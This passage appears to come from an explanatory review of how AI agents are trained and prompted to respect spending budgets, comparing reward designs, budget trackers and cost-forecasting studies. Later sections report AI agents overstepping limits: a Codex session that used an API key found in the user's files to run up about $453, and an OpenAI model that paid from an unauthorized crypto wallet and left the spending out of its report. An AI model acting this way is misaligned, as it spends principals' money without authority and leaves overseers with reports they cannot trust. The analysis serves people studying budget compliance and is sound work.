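Under Gate, training reinforces only the $9 success. The $14 and $20 attempts, which had positive advantages before, now count as failures. Trunc gives the same four advantages, but under Gate they also apply to what the agent did after passing $10, so training directly discourages those actions. Under Trunc those actions never happen, so training has no effect on them.

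Gate-Neg reinforces the $6 attempt even though it failed, because a failure within budget scores zero and the group's average is −0.25. Reinforcing such failures could teach an agent to give up too easily. If seven of eight attempts overspend and the eighth quits after $1, the eighth has an advantage of +0.875. Groups that contain a success within budget counteract this, because such a success always scores a full point more than quitting. On tasks where these successes are very rare, the correction may happen too seldom.

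But Gate-Neg ranks the outcomes correctly when the budget is an authorization limit. A firm that authorizes only $10 would rather have the job left unfinished, with an honest message saying so, than finished for $14.

Linear-Mag reinforces the $14 attempt, which went 40 percent over budget, so training makes the agent more likely to overspend again. The 0.2 deduction was smaller than the benefit of succeeding, so the attempt still scored 0.8, above the group average of 0.575. Sigmoid-Gate also reinforces it, though less. Dual starts with no learned charge, so at first it gives the same advantages as Linear-Mag. It discourages the $14 attempt only once the charge exceeds 0.45, close to its ceiling of 0.5.

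These signs depend on the other attempts in the group. If more of them had succeeded within $10, the average would have been higher and the $14 attempt could have fallen below it. A graded penalty therefore becomes more effective as an agent improves on tasks it can complete within budget, but the limit matters most on tasks it can't complete within budget.

### What each reward teaches when the budget is too small

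Suppose the agent has spent $9 of its $10 budget without success. One more training run would cost $3.50 and bring the total to $12.50, and nothing cheaper would help. If the agent stops, the attempt fails within budget and scores zero under all six rewards. The expected score for continuing depends on the probability *p* that the run succeeds.

With a reward for success alone, continuing scores *p* on average, so it is better to continue whenever there is any chance of success. Linear-Mag deducts 0.125 for going 25 percent over budget, which makes continuing worthwhile on average when *p* is above 12.5 percent. The threshold is about 24.5 percent under Sigmoid-Gate and 62.5 percent under Dual with the penalty at its maximum. An agent that has learned these thresholds well will overspend when the odds are good and stop when they are poor. This is appropriate if the principal accepts overspending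 when success is likely enough, but an agent given a limit should not overspend whatever the odds.

Under Gate, stopping and continuing past the budget both score zero whatever *p* is. Training encourages the agent to finish within budget but gives it no reason to stop when it can't, so what it does then will depend on habits it learned elsewhere. Of the rewards that let an attempt continue past the budget, only Gate-Neg favours stopping at every value of *p*, because any overspending scores −1.

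The cap on the Linear-Mag deduction makes it even less like a limit, because spending beyond $20 doesn't lower the score any further. An attempt that spends $2,000 and succeeds scores 0.5, the same as one that spends $20, and both score higher than a failure that kept to the $10. Sigmoid-Gate's deduction keeps growing but never reaches 1, so an overspending success always scores higher than a failure within budget.

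Lamb and colleagues deliberately capped Dual's learned charge so that an overspending success would never score below a failure within budget. That ordering is reasonable for their goal of getting as much success as possible from an inference budget. It would be wrong for a firm that does not permit its agent to spend more than $10.

A developer could also make Linear-Mag deduct 1.5 points from any attempt over budget, in addition to the graded amount. No success could then make up for a breach, and the formula would still distinguish small breaches from large ones. The result would be a version of Gate-Neg with a penalty that grows with the size of the breach. The danger of a graded penalty thus depends mostly on whether the deduction for the smallest breach exceeds the reward for a success.

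### The case for graded penalties

If the same four attempts have a budget of $5, all of them overspend, including the one that fails. Gate scores every attempt 0 and Gate-Neg scores every attempt −1. In both cases the advantages are all zero, so the group contributes nothing to training. Dual's learned charge has no effect either, because it lowers every score by the same amount and cancels out.

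The Linear-Mag scores are −0.1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, which give advantages of −0.475, +0.225, +0.125 and +0.125. Training favours the $9 success over the $14 and $20 ones, which moves the agent towards cheaper ways of succeeding. Some attempts may eventually succeed for less than $5, and Gate could then reinforce them. If all four attempts had failed, Linear-Mag would still have favoured the $6 attempt because it overspent the least.

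The drawback of this signal is that, for now, training also reinforces spending $20 on a $5 budget. The linear deduction stops growing at twice the budget, so it is the same for the $14 and $20 attempts. Sigmoid-Gate separates them, but only by about 0.05.

Uninformative groups are a real problem in Lamb and colleagues' experiments. They based the AppWorld training budgets on what an agent trained for success alone had spent, and set the smallest budget at the 1st percentile of that spending. An agent with the same spending habits would stay within that budget in about one attempt in a hundred, so only about 8 percent of groups of eight would contain even one such attempt, and it might fail. Lamb and colleagues note that early in training, at tight budgets, every attempt in a group may overspend and fail. The agent then learns nothing from an overspending penalty alone.

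Varying the budgets reduces the difficulty. The largest of the six training budgets was at the 90th percentile, so most attempts with ordinary spending would fit within it and Gate would have many successes to reinforce. If the model learns to spend less there and this carries over to tighter budgets, successes will begin to appear at those budgets too. This may partly explain why the simple Gate reward did better in the experiments than Lamb and colleagues expected. Training could also begin with generous budgets and tighten them gradually. Lamb and colleagues cite earlier work that did this with token budgets.

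A developer who wants a limit could also start with a graded penalty and switch to Gate-Neg once successes within budget are common. Lamb and colleagues did not test this, and it might not work well, because the second stage would have to undo any habit of overspending that the first stage rewarded.

### Penalties in released models

Developers of released models already penalize spending, but mostly to make answers cheaper. Lamb and colleagues credit one of their rewards, Gate-Neg, to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. They credit another, a penalty that starts with the first token, to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model released that September.

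According to Lamb and colleagues, Moonshot used a reward with a step in it for Kimi K3's separately trained effort levels. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) presents training at several effort levels as a way to improve generalization and performance on long tasks, and does not mention permission to spend. Users select an effort level instead of an amount. Kimi's developer documentation page *Reasoning Effort* lists "low", "high" and "max", with "max" as the default. Moonshot therefore appears to use the step to produce distinct effort levels, although a sharp step is the right shape for teaching a limit.

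DeepSeek's purpose is explicit. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduces its penalty by noting that the number of output tokens largely determines the cost of running the model, and describes the result as control over the trade-off between cost and quality "without imposing a hard token budget". During training, the prompt states an effort level *e* between 1 and 100, and the reward includes a deduction for reasoning tokens:

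$$\text{deduction} = \min\left(D_{\max},\; k(e)\,\frac{\ell}{L}\right), \qquad k(e) = k_0 \exp\left(-\frac{e - e_{\min}}{\tau}\right)$$

ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, *L* a reference length and *D*_max the largest possible deduction. *k*(*e*) is the price of reasoning, which is highest at the lowest effort level and falls by about 63 percent each time the effort rises by τ. The training algorithm compares attempts only with others at the same effort level, much as Lamb and colleagues compare attempts only within the same budget.

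DeepSeek justifies the formula by arguing that the model should ideally stop reasoning when the penalty for the next token equals the resulting increase in the probability of a correct answer. If the penalty is 0.01 per thousand tokens, another thousand tokens are worthwhile as long as they raise that probability by more than one percentage point. The stopping point therefore varies by problem, since a hard problem may benefit from far more reasoning than an easy one.

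The published measurements fit this description. At effort 25, the model used an average of 4,600 tokens per response on AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 29,100 on the much harder MathArena Apex 2025. Raising the effort to 100 increased the averages to 11,400 and 86,100, and accuracy on the harder set rose from 25.3 to 65.6 percent. The setting controls token use quite smoothly within each benchmark, but at the same setting the model uses more than six times as many tokens on Apex as on AIME. A user therefore could not set a limit of 20,000 tokens by choosing an effort level.

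Lamb and colleagues' adaptation, Linear-Cost, does include the budget. It subtracts half of *c* from the score, up to a maximum of 1. With a budget of $10, this deducts 0.05 for each dollar spent, starting from the first. In the four-attempt example, the $14 success still has a positive advantage of about +0.16. Unlike Linear-Mag, this reward is also higher for a $6 success than for a $9 one, so it encourages efficiency even within the budget.

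Other developers use similar methods. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes how Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a stated effort level between 0 and 1 and a per-token penalty that depended on that level, although the company has not published the formula. The earlier DeepSeek V4 had separately trained versions for different modes, each with its own length penalty. The maximum-effort mode had the mildest penalty and allowed the longest outputs.

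Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra comes closest to separating a token limit from a penalty for using tokens. According to Raschka, it has a shorter reasoning mode, learned partly from rewards adjusted for length, which a user can combine with a token budget for reasoning. If the model is still reasoning near the limit, the software around it enforces the budget by closing the reasoning section and making the model go on to its answer. Nvidia also trained the model on examples that prepare it for such limits.

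## What agents do when they are given an explicit budget

Changing the reward requires retraining the model, which takes much more compute than telling the existing model its budget.

### Showing search agents what they have left

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents that answer obscure factual questions by searching the web and opening pages. Their main benchmark was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching. Each agent had one budget for searches and another for opening pages, and the harness ended the attempt when either ran out.

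Raising the tool limit alone improved accuracy only slightly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3 percent of the questions correctly with 10 uses of each tool, 10.5 percent with 30 and 12.6 percent with 100. When the limit rose from 30 to 100, the average number of searches rose only from 13.8 to 14.2. The agent typically stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck, and it had no information about how many searches it had left.

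The team then added a Budget Tracker, a short block of text after each tool result that lists how much of each allowance the agent has used and has left. At a limit of 100, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 12.6 to 14.6 percent and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2 to 14.0. These gains are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, but the score rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. With the tracker and a limit of only 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8 percent, about the same as without the tracker at a limit of 100, and the cost per question fell from 9.9 cents to 6.8.

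The tracker gives advice as well as numbers. Its prompt recommends three to five searches at once while at least 70 percent of the budget remains, and a single focused search once less than 30 percent is left. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the advice.

The same team's full system, BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), scored 24.6 percent on BrowseComp, nearly twice the plain agent's 12.6. Most of that gain came from other components:

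| Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 uses of each tool | Correct answers on BrowseComp |
|---|---|
| No budget information | 12.6% |
| Budget Tracker | 14.6% |
| Tracker, a planning checklist and a check of each proposed answer, stopping at the first answer that passes | 18.7% |
| Full BATS, which keeps making new attempts until the budget runs out | 24.6% |

Seeing the budget accounts for 2 of the 12 percentage points, and the repeated attempts for almost 6. BATS also used far more of its budget than the plain agent, although both had the same limits. It averaged 87 searches per question and cost about $1.10, compared with 14 searches and 9.9 cents for the plain agent. The extra spending doesn't fully explain the better results, because BATS still did better for the same number of tool calls when the team let the plain agent make repeated attempts and took its most common answer.

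Knowing the limit made a bigger difference in programming. On the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash with a limit of 50 tool calls fixed 36.8 percent without the tracker and 55.4 percent with it, using about 46 calls either way. An agent that doesn't know its limit may still be investigating when the harness stops it, before it has submitted a repair. Raising the limit to 70 calls without the tracker increased the share fixed to 63.0 percent. A higher limit didn't help on BrowseComp because the agent seldom reached the original one.

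Because the harness enforced every limit, these experiments can't show whether an agent would have stopped by itself.

### Can agents predict what a task will cost?

An agent that means to stay within its budget can still plan badly. If the agent in the classifier example expects to spend $35 but needs $60, it will reach its $50 limit with a half-trained classifier, which is when it will be most tempted to overspend.

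Lin and colleagues designed *BAGEN* to measure this kind of foresight. They recorded complete runs without a budget constraint, then replayed each run up to a given turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. They tested five models in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, search questions, SWE-bench and the Warehouse simulation.

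Models that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at forecasting. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, in 75.8 percent of runs, but its ranges contained the true figure only 23.1 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 71.1 percent of runs, and its ranges contained the true figure 36.5 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues report an overall correlation with task success of about 0.35, but in one place they give this figure for the accuracy of the ranges and in another for predictions of success or failure. With at most 20 pairs of model and environment, a correlation of that size is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so it is safest to treat task scores as a poor guide to forecasting ability.

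In all 20 pairs, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, and the weaker models were more optimistic. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Their forecasts turned sharply pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

Lin and colleagues describe this as continuing to spend on tasks unlikely to succeed. That is an inference, because they asked for the estimates after recording the runs. No agent judged a task hopeless and then chose to continue. The finding suggests poor judgment about costs more than disregard for a limit.

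The forecasts were still useful. If the harness had stopped each run the first time the model forecast "impossible", it would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A principal could use the same forecast to have the agent ask for more money, or report that the job won't fit the budget, while most of the budget is still unspent.

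Training improved some of this. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was initially right 25.5 percent of the time about whether it would finish a Sokoban puzzle, and about 90 percent of the time after learning from example answers. It was less accurate at estimating the amount. Its ranges contained the true figure 10.5 percent of the time at first and 47 percent after training with both example answers and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model either declared everything impossible or gave answers in an invalid format.

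### Checking each purchase in advance

Most budget experiments count tokens or tool calls, but *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used invented prices. Its 765 tasks came from StableToolBench, a benchmark in which agents call simulated versions of commercial APIs, and each task had about 20 tools available. Each tool had a random price between 5 and 50 units per call, and the budget was always 50 units, enough for about two calls at the average price.

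Without any information about costs, two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano, stayed within a budget of 50 units in 34.5 and 24.7 percent of tasks, respectively. When the prompt listed prices and spending so far, this rose to 67.2 and 87.6 percent. Nothing stopped the agents from overspending in either version, so the difference is good evidence that giving them this information helps to some extent. But GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on about a third of the tasks, often by repeating calls that had already failed.

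The team's own system, INTENT, leaves the model unchanged and adds a check before every purchase. A second, trained model simulates the rest of the agent's plan on the assumption that every call returns what the agent wants. The system then allows for failures by dividing the price of each planned call by its estimated chance of success, and permits the purchase only if

$$\gamma \sum_{k} \frac{c_k}{\rho_k} \le B_t$$

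where *c*ₖ is the price of planned call *k*, ρₖ its chance of success and *B*ₜ the money left. The setting γ makes the check stricter or more lenient. Suppose an agent has 30 units left and plans a call for 10 units with a 50 percent chance of success, then one for 8 units with an 80 percent chance. The expected costs are 20 and 10, so with γ at 1 the plan just fits. If the first call had only a 40 percent chance, the total would be 35. INTENT would then block the call and show the agent the simulated plan so that it could look for a cheaper one.

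INTENT also blocks any call that costs more than the money left, so it stayed within budget in every task. With INTENT, GPT-4.1 mini solved 63.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 30.9 percent when it was given only the prices. GPT-5 nano's share rose from 48.5 to 76.0 percent. The two models used 1.7 and 2.4 times as many tokens as a plain agent. The team also tested BATS on the same tasks. It solved about 53 percent with either model and used at least four times as many tokens as the plain agent.

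Liu, Tian and colleagues argue against training agents to do this job because prices change after training, new tools appear, and a service can become less reliable without any change to its description. The agent would therefore need frequent retraining, and each round would require real purchases. The agent can also word a tool call in so many ways that good wordings would be hard to find through training.

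This is a strong argument against teaching an agent which tools are worth their price, but a weaker one against teaching it to stop at a budget stated in its prompt, because that budget can change without retraining. A firm may want both an agent that tends to stay within a $50 budget and software that tracks current prices.

### Rewarding fewer tool calls

A developer can also discourage tool use in general without telling the agent any limit. *Acting Less is Reasoning More* (Wang et al., 2025) introduced OTC, a method that rewards an agent for correct answers and gives more credit to those that took fewer tool calls. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao et al., 2026) reports that OTC judges how economical an attempt is by comparing it with the shortest correct attempt in the same group.

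This standard changes as the agent does. Suppose the correct attempts at a question used three, five and nine searches. Training favours the three-search attempt, and soon most attempts use three. If an attempt then succeeds with a single search, perhaps through a lucky guess, the standard drops to one search, even though nobody has decided that the question needs only one.

Papers disagree about how well OTC works. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, says it removes redundant calls without losing accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports consistent losses, including a 14.2 percent drop in exact-match accuracy. That comparison used a very small model and allowed only one tool call per problem, compared with three in OTC's own experiments, so the test may have been harsher than typical use. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns more generally that aggressive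 efficiency penalties can make training unstable and hurt final performance.

In the worst case, the agent stops using tools, as Srinivasan's small network did when the penalty for each call was high enough. When Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional efficiency reward, its number of calls fell towards zero partway through training. Their alternative reward sets a reference number of calls for each task before training starts, based on the essential steps in a known successful attempt. An extra call therefore lowers the score more on a three-call task than on a ten-call task, and a failed attempt always scores below a successful one, however many calls it saves. With this reward, none of their three models stopped calling tools. On GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks with several tools, most versions solved more problems with fewer calls, but on four other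 sets of questions the middle-sized model made fewer calls and lost some accuracy.

By the team's count, an agent could have dropped or merged 68 percent of the calls in 221 GAIA runs without losing the evidence for its answer. But an agent trained this way learns only to make fewer calls and gets no practice at following a stated budget. If it normally makes three calls, it will stay within a budget of ten and exceed a budget of two.

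### Training on many different budgets

Lamb and colleagues trained two open models, the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, changing the stated budget from episode to episode. They trained a separate agent for each combination of model, environment, resource and reward, so each agent practiced with many budgets but only one kind of resource.

Most of the work used AppWorld, with budgets for steps, API calls or tokens. The main test used 168 tasks not seen in training, with four attempts per task at each budget. The second training environment was BabyAI, a grid of rooms and objects described in text, where an agent might have to find a door and open it. The agent sees only a small area in front of it. Its budget counts turns, and it can send several moves in one turn. Sending more moves at once can therefore use fewer turns, but the agent risks moving into areas it hasn't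 seen. One agent with a budget of seven turns worked out that its route should take at most five and finished in four.

The team used two main measures. Budget utility is the share of attempts that solve the task within the budget, and natural compliance is the share that end within the budget, solved or not, when nothing cuts them off:

$$U(b) = \Pr(\text{success and } C \le b), \qquad \text{Comp}(b) = \Pr(C \le b)$$

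Here *C* is what the attempt spent and *b* is the stated budget. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts. It stays within budget on 60, of which 45 succeed, and overspends on 40, of which 25 succeed. Its budget utility is 45 percent and its natural compliance is 60 percent, while its success rate on an ordinary benchmark would be 70 percent. An agent that gave up immediately on every task would have perfect compliance but zero utility, so neither measure is enough alone.

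#### The untrained models and the success-only baseline

All the agents received the same instructions, including to solve the task "while staying strictly within" the budget, but the untrained models still did poorly. With a budget of 36 steps, more than any they could have seen in training, the larger model solved 37 percent of the AppWorld tasks within budget and the smaller one 19 percent. Some of those failures reflect a lack of skill, since a weak agent fails at any budget. Compliance with the budget is more informative. The larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts across the whole range of budgets.

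The most important comparison for the argument about reward is with a baseline that Lamb and colleagues trained on success alone. It received the total and remaining budget at every turn, in training and in testing, but overspending never lowered its score. It did better than the untrained models but still complied poorly. Its spending depended on how hard the task was and hardly at all on the budget in the prompt.

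Lamb and colleagues based the AppWorld training budgets on this baseline's own spending and deliberately made some of them tight, so its low compliance is less surprising than it looks. The stronger evidence that it largely ignored the budget is that its spending barely changed when the stated budget did. An agent can see a budget thousands of times in training and learn nothing from it if the budget never affects its score.

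This supports a narrower claim than the argument that success-only training teaches agents to acquire resources, because the baseline could use up steps and tokens but AppWorld gave it no way to obtain a larger allowance. The results also do not show that training made the model use more resources, since the untrained model also exceeded its budget.

#### How the rewards compared

Most of the rewards that depended on the budget improved both measures. To compare the ten rewards, Lamb and colleagues calculated how far each fell short of the highest budget utility that any of them achieved at each budget. The average shortfall, which they call mean regret, covers eight settings: three kinds of budget in AppWorld and one in BabyAI, each with two model sizes.

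| Reward | Effect of spending on the score | Mean regret (percentage points) | Share of budgets where it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | graded deduction for overspending plus a learned charge | 2.92 | 10.8% |
| Gate | no credit for a success over budget | 3.33 | 12.4% |
| Linear-Cost | deduction from the first unit spent | 3.75 | 11.6% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | smooth deduction that grows with the excess | 3.82 | 20.1% |
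| Gate-Neg | −1 for any overspending | 6.00 | 16.1% |
| Trunc | the attempt stops at the limit | 7.56 | 6.6% |
| Linear-Mag | graded deduction for overspending alone | 14.01 | 3.1% |

The order of the top four is uncertain because the team trained most agents only once, and results vary between training runs. When the team retrained Linear-Mag with two other random seeds, its budget utility at medium budgets varied by about ten points. Sigmoid-Gate's varied by a few points, which is still more than the gap between first and fourth place. The large differences are more reliable. In the repeated runs, Linear-Mag generally stayed behind Sigmoid-Gate at tight and medium budgets.

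Linear-Mag's poor result is consistent with its tendency to reinforce successful runs that overspend. Without Dual's graded deduction, the learned charge had a mean regret of 7.46 points, so combining the two worked better than using either alone.

Gate clearly beat Trunc, probably because only Gate trains the agent on what it does after passing the limit. Budget utility counts only successes within the limit, so Trunc produced worse agents even for deployments that stop the agent at the limit. Trunc is cheaper to train with, because the developer doesn't pay for steps past the limit.

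Gate-Neg generally produced the highest natural compliance, but its regret was about three points higher than Gate's. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the fixed penalty makes the agent hesitate near the limit. Mean regret gives no credit for stopping within budget on a task the agent can't finish, so the table understates how well Gate-Neg suits an authorization limit.

When agents trained with Gate or Gate-Neg overspent, the excess was usually fairly small, even though neither reward penalizes a large excess more than a small one. In BabyAI, agents in general exceeded the budget by the most when it was tightest.

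#### Budgets and tasks outside the training set

The better agents also followed budgets they had not seen in training. In AppWorld, they followed budgets between the training values and, for steps and API calls, budgets outside the training range. The larger model was trained on step budgets from 10 to 29 and tested on budgets from 4 to 36. An agent that had only memorized what to do for each of the six training budgets probably could not have done this.

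Lamb and colleagues then tested the step-budget agents on 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some with unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a separate benchmark of 3,116 assistant tasks involving emails, calendars and contacts. Without further training, the better agents generally kept their lead over the untrained models and the success-only baseline, and agents trained with Gate-Neg remained among the most compliant. This encouraging result shows that attention to a stated budget can carry over to new work. However, ASTRA was not completely new to the agents, because it had been adapted so that they operated it through the same kind of Python code and received nearly the same instructions as in AppWorld.

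The results are much weaker evidence of how an agent would manage a firm's cloud account. Both models are small and belong to one family, each agent managed a single resource, and none of the budgets involved money or changed during an episode. The prompts also included advice on how to save each resource, and the team did not test the agents without it, so the effect of the training cannot be separated from that of the advice.

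### Limits that become targets

Agents trained with budget-dependent rewards generally used more steps and more tokens when the stated budget was larger. Setting a generous limit as a precaution can therefore increase spending. For example, if an agent would spend $45 of a $50 budget and $90 of a $100 budget, authorizing $100 doubles the bill.

The increase in spending may have been reasonable, because success generally rose with it, and an agent that has the budget to check its work before finishing should probably do so. The increase was clearest on hard tasks, where extra effort is most likely to help, which also supports this explanation. If spending had risen just as much on easy tasks that the agent could already solve with little spending, it would look more like the agent was using up its budget just because it was available.

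Still, most of the rewards gave the agent no reason to economize within the limit. Linear-Cost did give it a reason, and its mean regret was less than a point higher than Dual's. A developer who wants a firm ceiling and modest spending below it could combine a penalty for each unit used with a large penalty for crossing the limit, and the agent would probably succeed almost as often. The firm could similarly write that the job should cost about $15 and must never cost more than $50.

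Agents responded differently to API-call budgets, making many more calls on hard tasks but only slightly more when the stated allowance was larger. The wording of the prompts may partly explain the difference. The step-budget prompt instructed agents to plan the best use of their remaining steps, while the API-call prompt instructed them not to make a call "just in case". Lamb and colleagues did not test this explanation.

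Other systems also suggest that agents are more likely to treat a spending limit as a target when the prompt or harness encourages them to use what is left. The Budget Tracker tells agents to make the best use of the available resources. In one experiment, Liu, Wang and colleagues responded to each proposed answer by reminding the agent that budget remained and telling it to keep searching. BATS used 87 of its 100 searches because it starts a new attempt whenever there is budget left. INTENT only blocks plans that look too expensive, and agents using it spent on average 25 to 29 of their 50 units.

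These experiments show more about whether agents follow numbers than about whether they understand authority. The agents trained by Lamb and colleagues learned that exceeding the number in a certain part of the prompt lowers the score. The number was always genuine, nobody else offered a different one, and the agents had no way to ask for more. They never had to distinguish a limit set by the principal from an estimate, or from an email claiming that the budget had gone up. A direct test would change only the figure's meaning or source. An agent that understood authorization would stop at $50 if the principal had called it a limit, but would spend more if the principal had called it a rough guess and the result was worth it.

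No reward produced perfect compliance across all budgets and settings, even when the stated budget was clear and real. Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff, though their best agents would reach it less often and would more often have finished the job by then.

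## Spending that the budget does not count

Even a reliable cutoff limits only the spending it measures. In the classifier example, the $50 cloud budget does not cover the agent's tokens. Suppose the agent can reach 90 percent accuracy in two ways. It can make five training runs for $50 and use $4 of tokens, or it can first label several thousand extra emails itself, using $60 of tokens, and then make two runs for $20. A $50 cloud budget allows the first plan, which costs $54 in total. If the firm cuts the cloud budget to $20 to save money, only the labelling plan fits, and the total rises to $80.

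Let *x* be the use that the meter counts, *y* the use that it misses, and *P*(*x*, *y*) the chance of success. An agent that earns its reward by succeeding within a budget *B* solves

$$\max_{x,\,y}\; P(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le B$$

Because *y* does not appear in the condition, the agent gains from using more of it as long as that raises the chance of success even slightly. Cutting *B* tends to increase *y* when one resource can replace the other.

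An agent can spend more than its budget records by replacing a counted resource with an uncounted one, by paying from another source, or by handing work to sub-agents or separate programs. It can also change the meter or the limit itself. Substitution is often just good planning, but an agent that raises its own limit has almost certainly exceeded its authority.

### Substituting one resource for another

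In a harmless example from Lamb and colleagues' experiments, the budget counted steps but not the API calls made within each step. Under a budget of ten steps, their larger model made about 1.9 calls per step after training with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual, while the success-only baseline made about one. At those rates, an agent would make about 19 calls in ten steps instead of about ten. When the budget was a looser 32 steps, the budget-trained agents made only 1.5 to 1.6 calls per step.

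The agents did nothing wrong, since the calls were free and every agent's prompt, including the baseline's, had an instruction to put several calls into one step. But their general instructions were also to write small chunks of code and to make sure everything worked before any irreversible change. An agent that combines calls has fewer chances to check its work, and no meter counted those lost chances.

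Budget training explains less of the difference than the two headline figures suggest. At a budget of 15 steps, the untrained model made 1.45 calls per step, the budget-trained agents made 1.63 to 1.76, and the baseline made 1.03. More than half of the gap between the budget-trained agents and the baseline therefore comes from the baseline making fewer calls per step than the untrained model. The averages also include only episodes that ended within budget, and an agent that combines its calls is more likely to finish in time. The rise in calls per step as the budget tightened is better evidence of substitution, although excluding episodes that ran over budget may have contributed to it.

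A budget set in API calls did not count thinking either, so an agent short of calls could reason at greater length instead. Lamb and colleagues gave the larger model a separate allowance of 768 thinking tokens and the smaller one 512, so neither could do much of this.

A meter can also miss reasoning unintentionally. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested software that estimates the highest possible cost of each request and blocks any that might exceed the budget. The estimate relies on a maximum output length, but some providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that this maximum does not limit, so the real charge can exceed the estimate. For such models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own reasoning controls.

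### Paying from another source

*My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum by the user dev112, describes an agent that charged its work to a different account. In mid-July 2026, dev112 divided a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions, which ran on a ChatGPT subscription. Each session had a brief to keep working until its batch was complete. The brief prohibited use of the ChatGPT website but did not mention OpenAI's API, which OpenAI bills separately.

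By dev112's account, one session reached the subscription's usage limit and wrote scripts that called the API instead. The scripts took the API key from the settings file of dev112's own application, which was a few folders above the session's own. On 19 July, they made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. They could also call Google's Gemini models with a key from the same file, and Google billed for that too. The application used the same Gemini key, so dev112 could not work out the agent's share.

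The organization's account had a $600 spending limit, alerts at 80 and 100 percent of the limit, and a $600 monthly cap on automatic card payments. The bill for July was $812.47. dev112 concluded that the limit had triggered notifications but had not stopped spending. Even if it had stopped spending at $600, the session could have used at least $240 first, because the rest of the month's usage came to only about $359.

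The order of events is less certain than the post suggests. dev112 says the usage-limit message came before the scripts, but the transcript line numbers quoted in the post place the scripts near the beginning of the session and the message at the end. The session may have reached a limit more than once. It may also have used the API from early on, since a script that calls a model is an ordinary way to analyse thousands of images. If so, the agent had never treated the subscription and the API as separate bills, and running out of the subscription did not cause it to start using the API.

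In either case, dev112's implied budget for the API was zero. In dev112's experience, another coding agent, Claude Code, had always stopped to ask before spending money, and dev112 had assumed that Codex would too.

One forum reply described the problem as a gap in governance, in which "access to a billable credential was effectively treated as authority to incur cost". The key let the agent pay, but it was there so that the application could run. Nobody had given the agent an amount to spend or a purpose to spend it on. The same reply proposed that Codex ask before moving from a subscription to paid API use, and that the user's approval cover a fixed sum for the task. dev112 agreed, on the grounds that people would soon click through a plain yes-or-no question without reading it.

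Another participant called the incident a user error because dev112 had left valuable keys within reach of an agent that needed them to continue. dev112 accepted responsibility for the set-up and had already criticized the brief for leaving out the API. This view has some merit, since an agent might reasonably read a list of prohibitions as complete, and an instruction to keep working until the job is done encourages it to find a way to continue.

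This is sound advice about precautions, but it doesn't establish that the agent had permission. A decorator who runs out of paint may not buy more with a card found in the customer's kitchen just because the customer never mentioned the card. The usage-limit message also listed two legitimate options, buying more credits or waiting until 25 July, and a person could have chosen between them. A user cannot list every account an agent might find, so a rule allowing anything the brief doesn't mention would make almost any budget easy to avoid.

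The habit that led to the incident, trying another way when one fails, is often useful. One participant pointed out that when Codex cannot connect to the code-hosting service GitHub in one way, it tries another. dev112 wanted that persistence but observed that none of those alternatives costs money. Training on success alone would reinforce both free workarounds and unauthorized spending if both led to finished tasks. To teach the difference, a training environment would need some obstacles that the agent is allowed to work around and others that it can remove only by spending money without permission.

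OpenAI disclosed a similar case. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 an internal research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app. Testing the app required paying fees on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. When the model failed to get free tokens for the fees, it paid from a wallet it had no permission to use. The case is worrying because the agent found other resources when the supplied ones ran out, though "robbed" is a strong word for taking tokens of little real-world value.

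Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, adds that the model left the spending out of its report. A principal who relied on that report to track spending would have recorded a cost of zero, whether or not the model meant to conceal anything.

### Sub-agents and child processes

An agent that hands work to helpers can multiply its spending without any single helper using much. *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (2026) estimates that token use in Codex grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, so a parent with eight helpers incurs charges for nine agents. According to *Subagents*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, Codex by default allows at most six agent threads open at once and prevents sub-agents from creating their own. The page warns that allowing deeper nesting can cause repeated delegation and higher token use, even with the thread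 limit in place.

A limit on how many agents work at once doesn't limit how many work in total. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user counted about 120 sub-agents in a single thread. The user also found that a new sub-agent inherits the parent's conversation history by default, without some of the reasoning and tool-call records. If the inherited history were 100,000 tokens long, 120 sub-agents would take in 12 million tokens before doing any new work. A meter that counted only the parent's tokens would include none of those 12 million.

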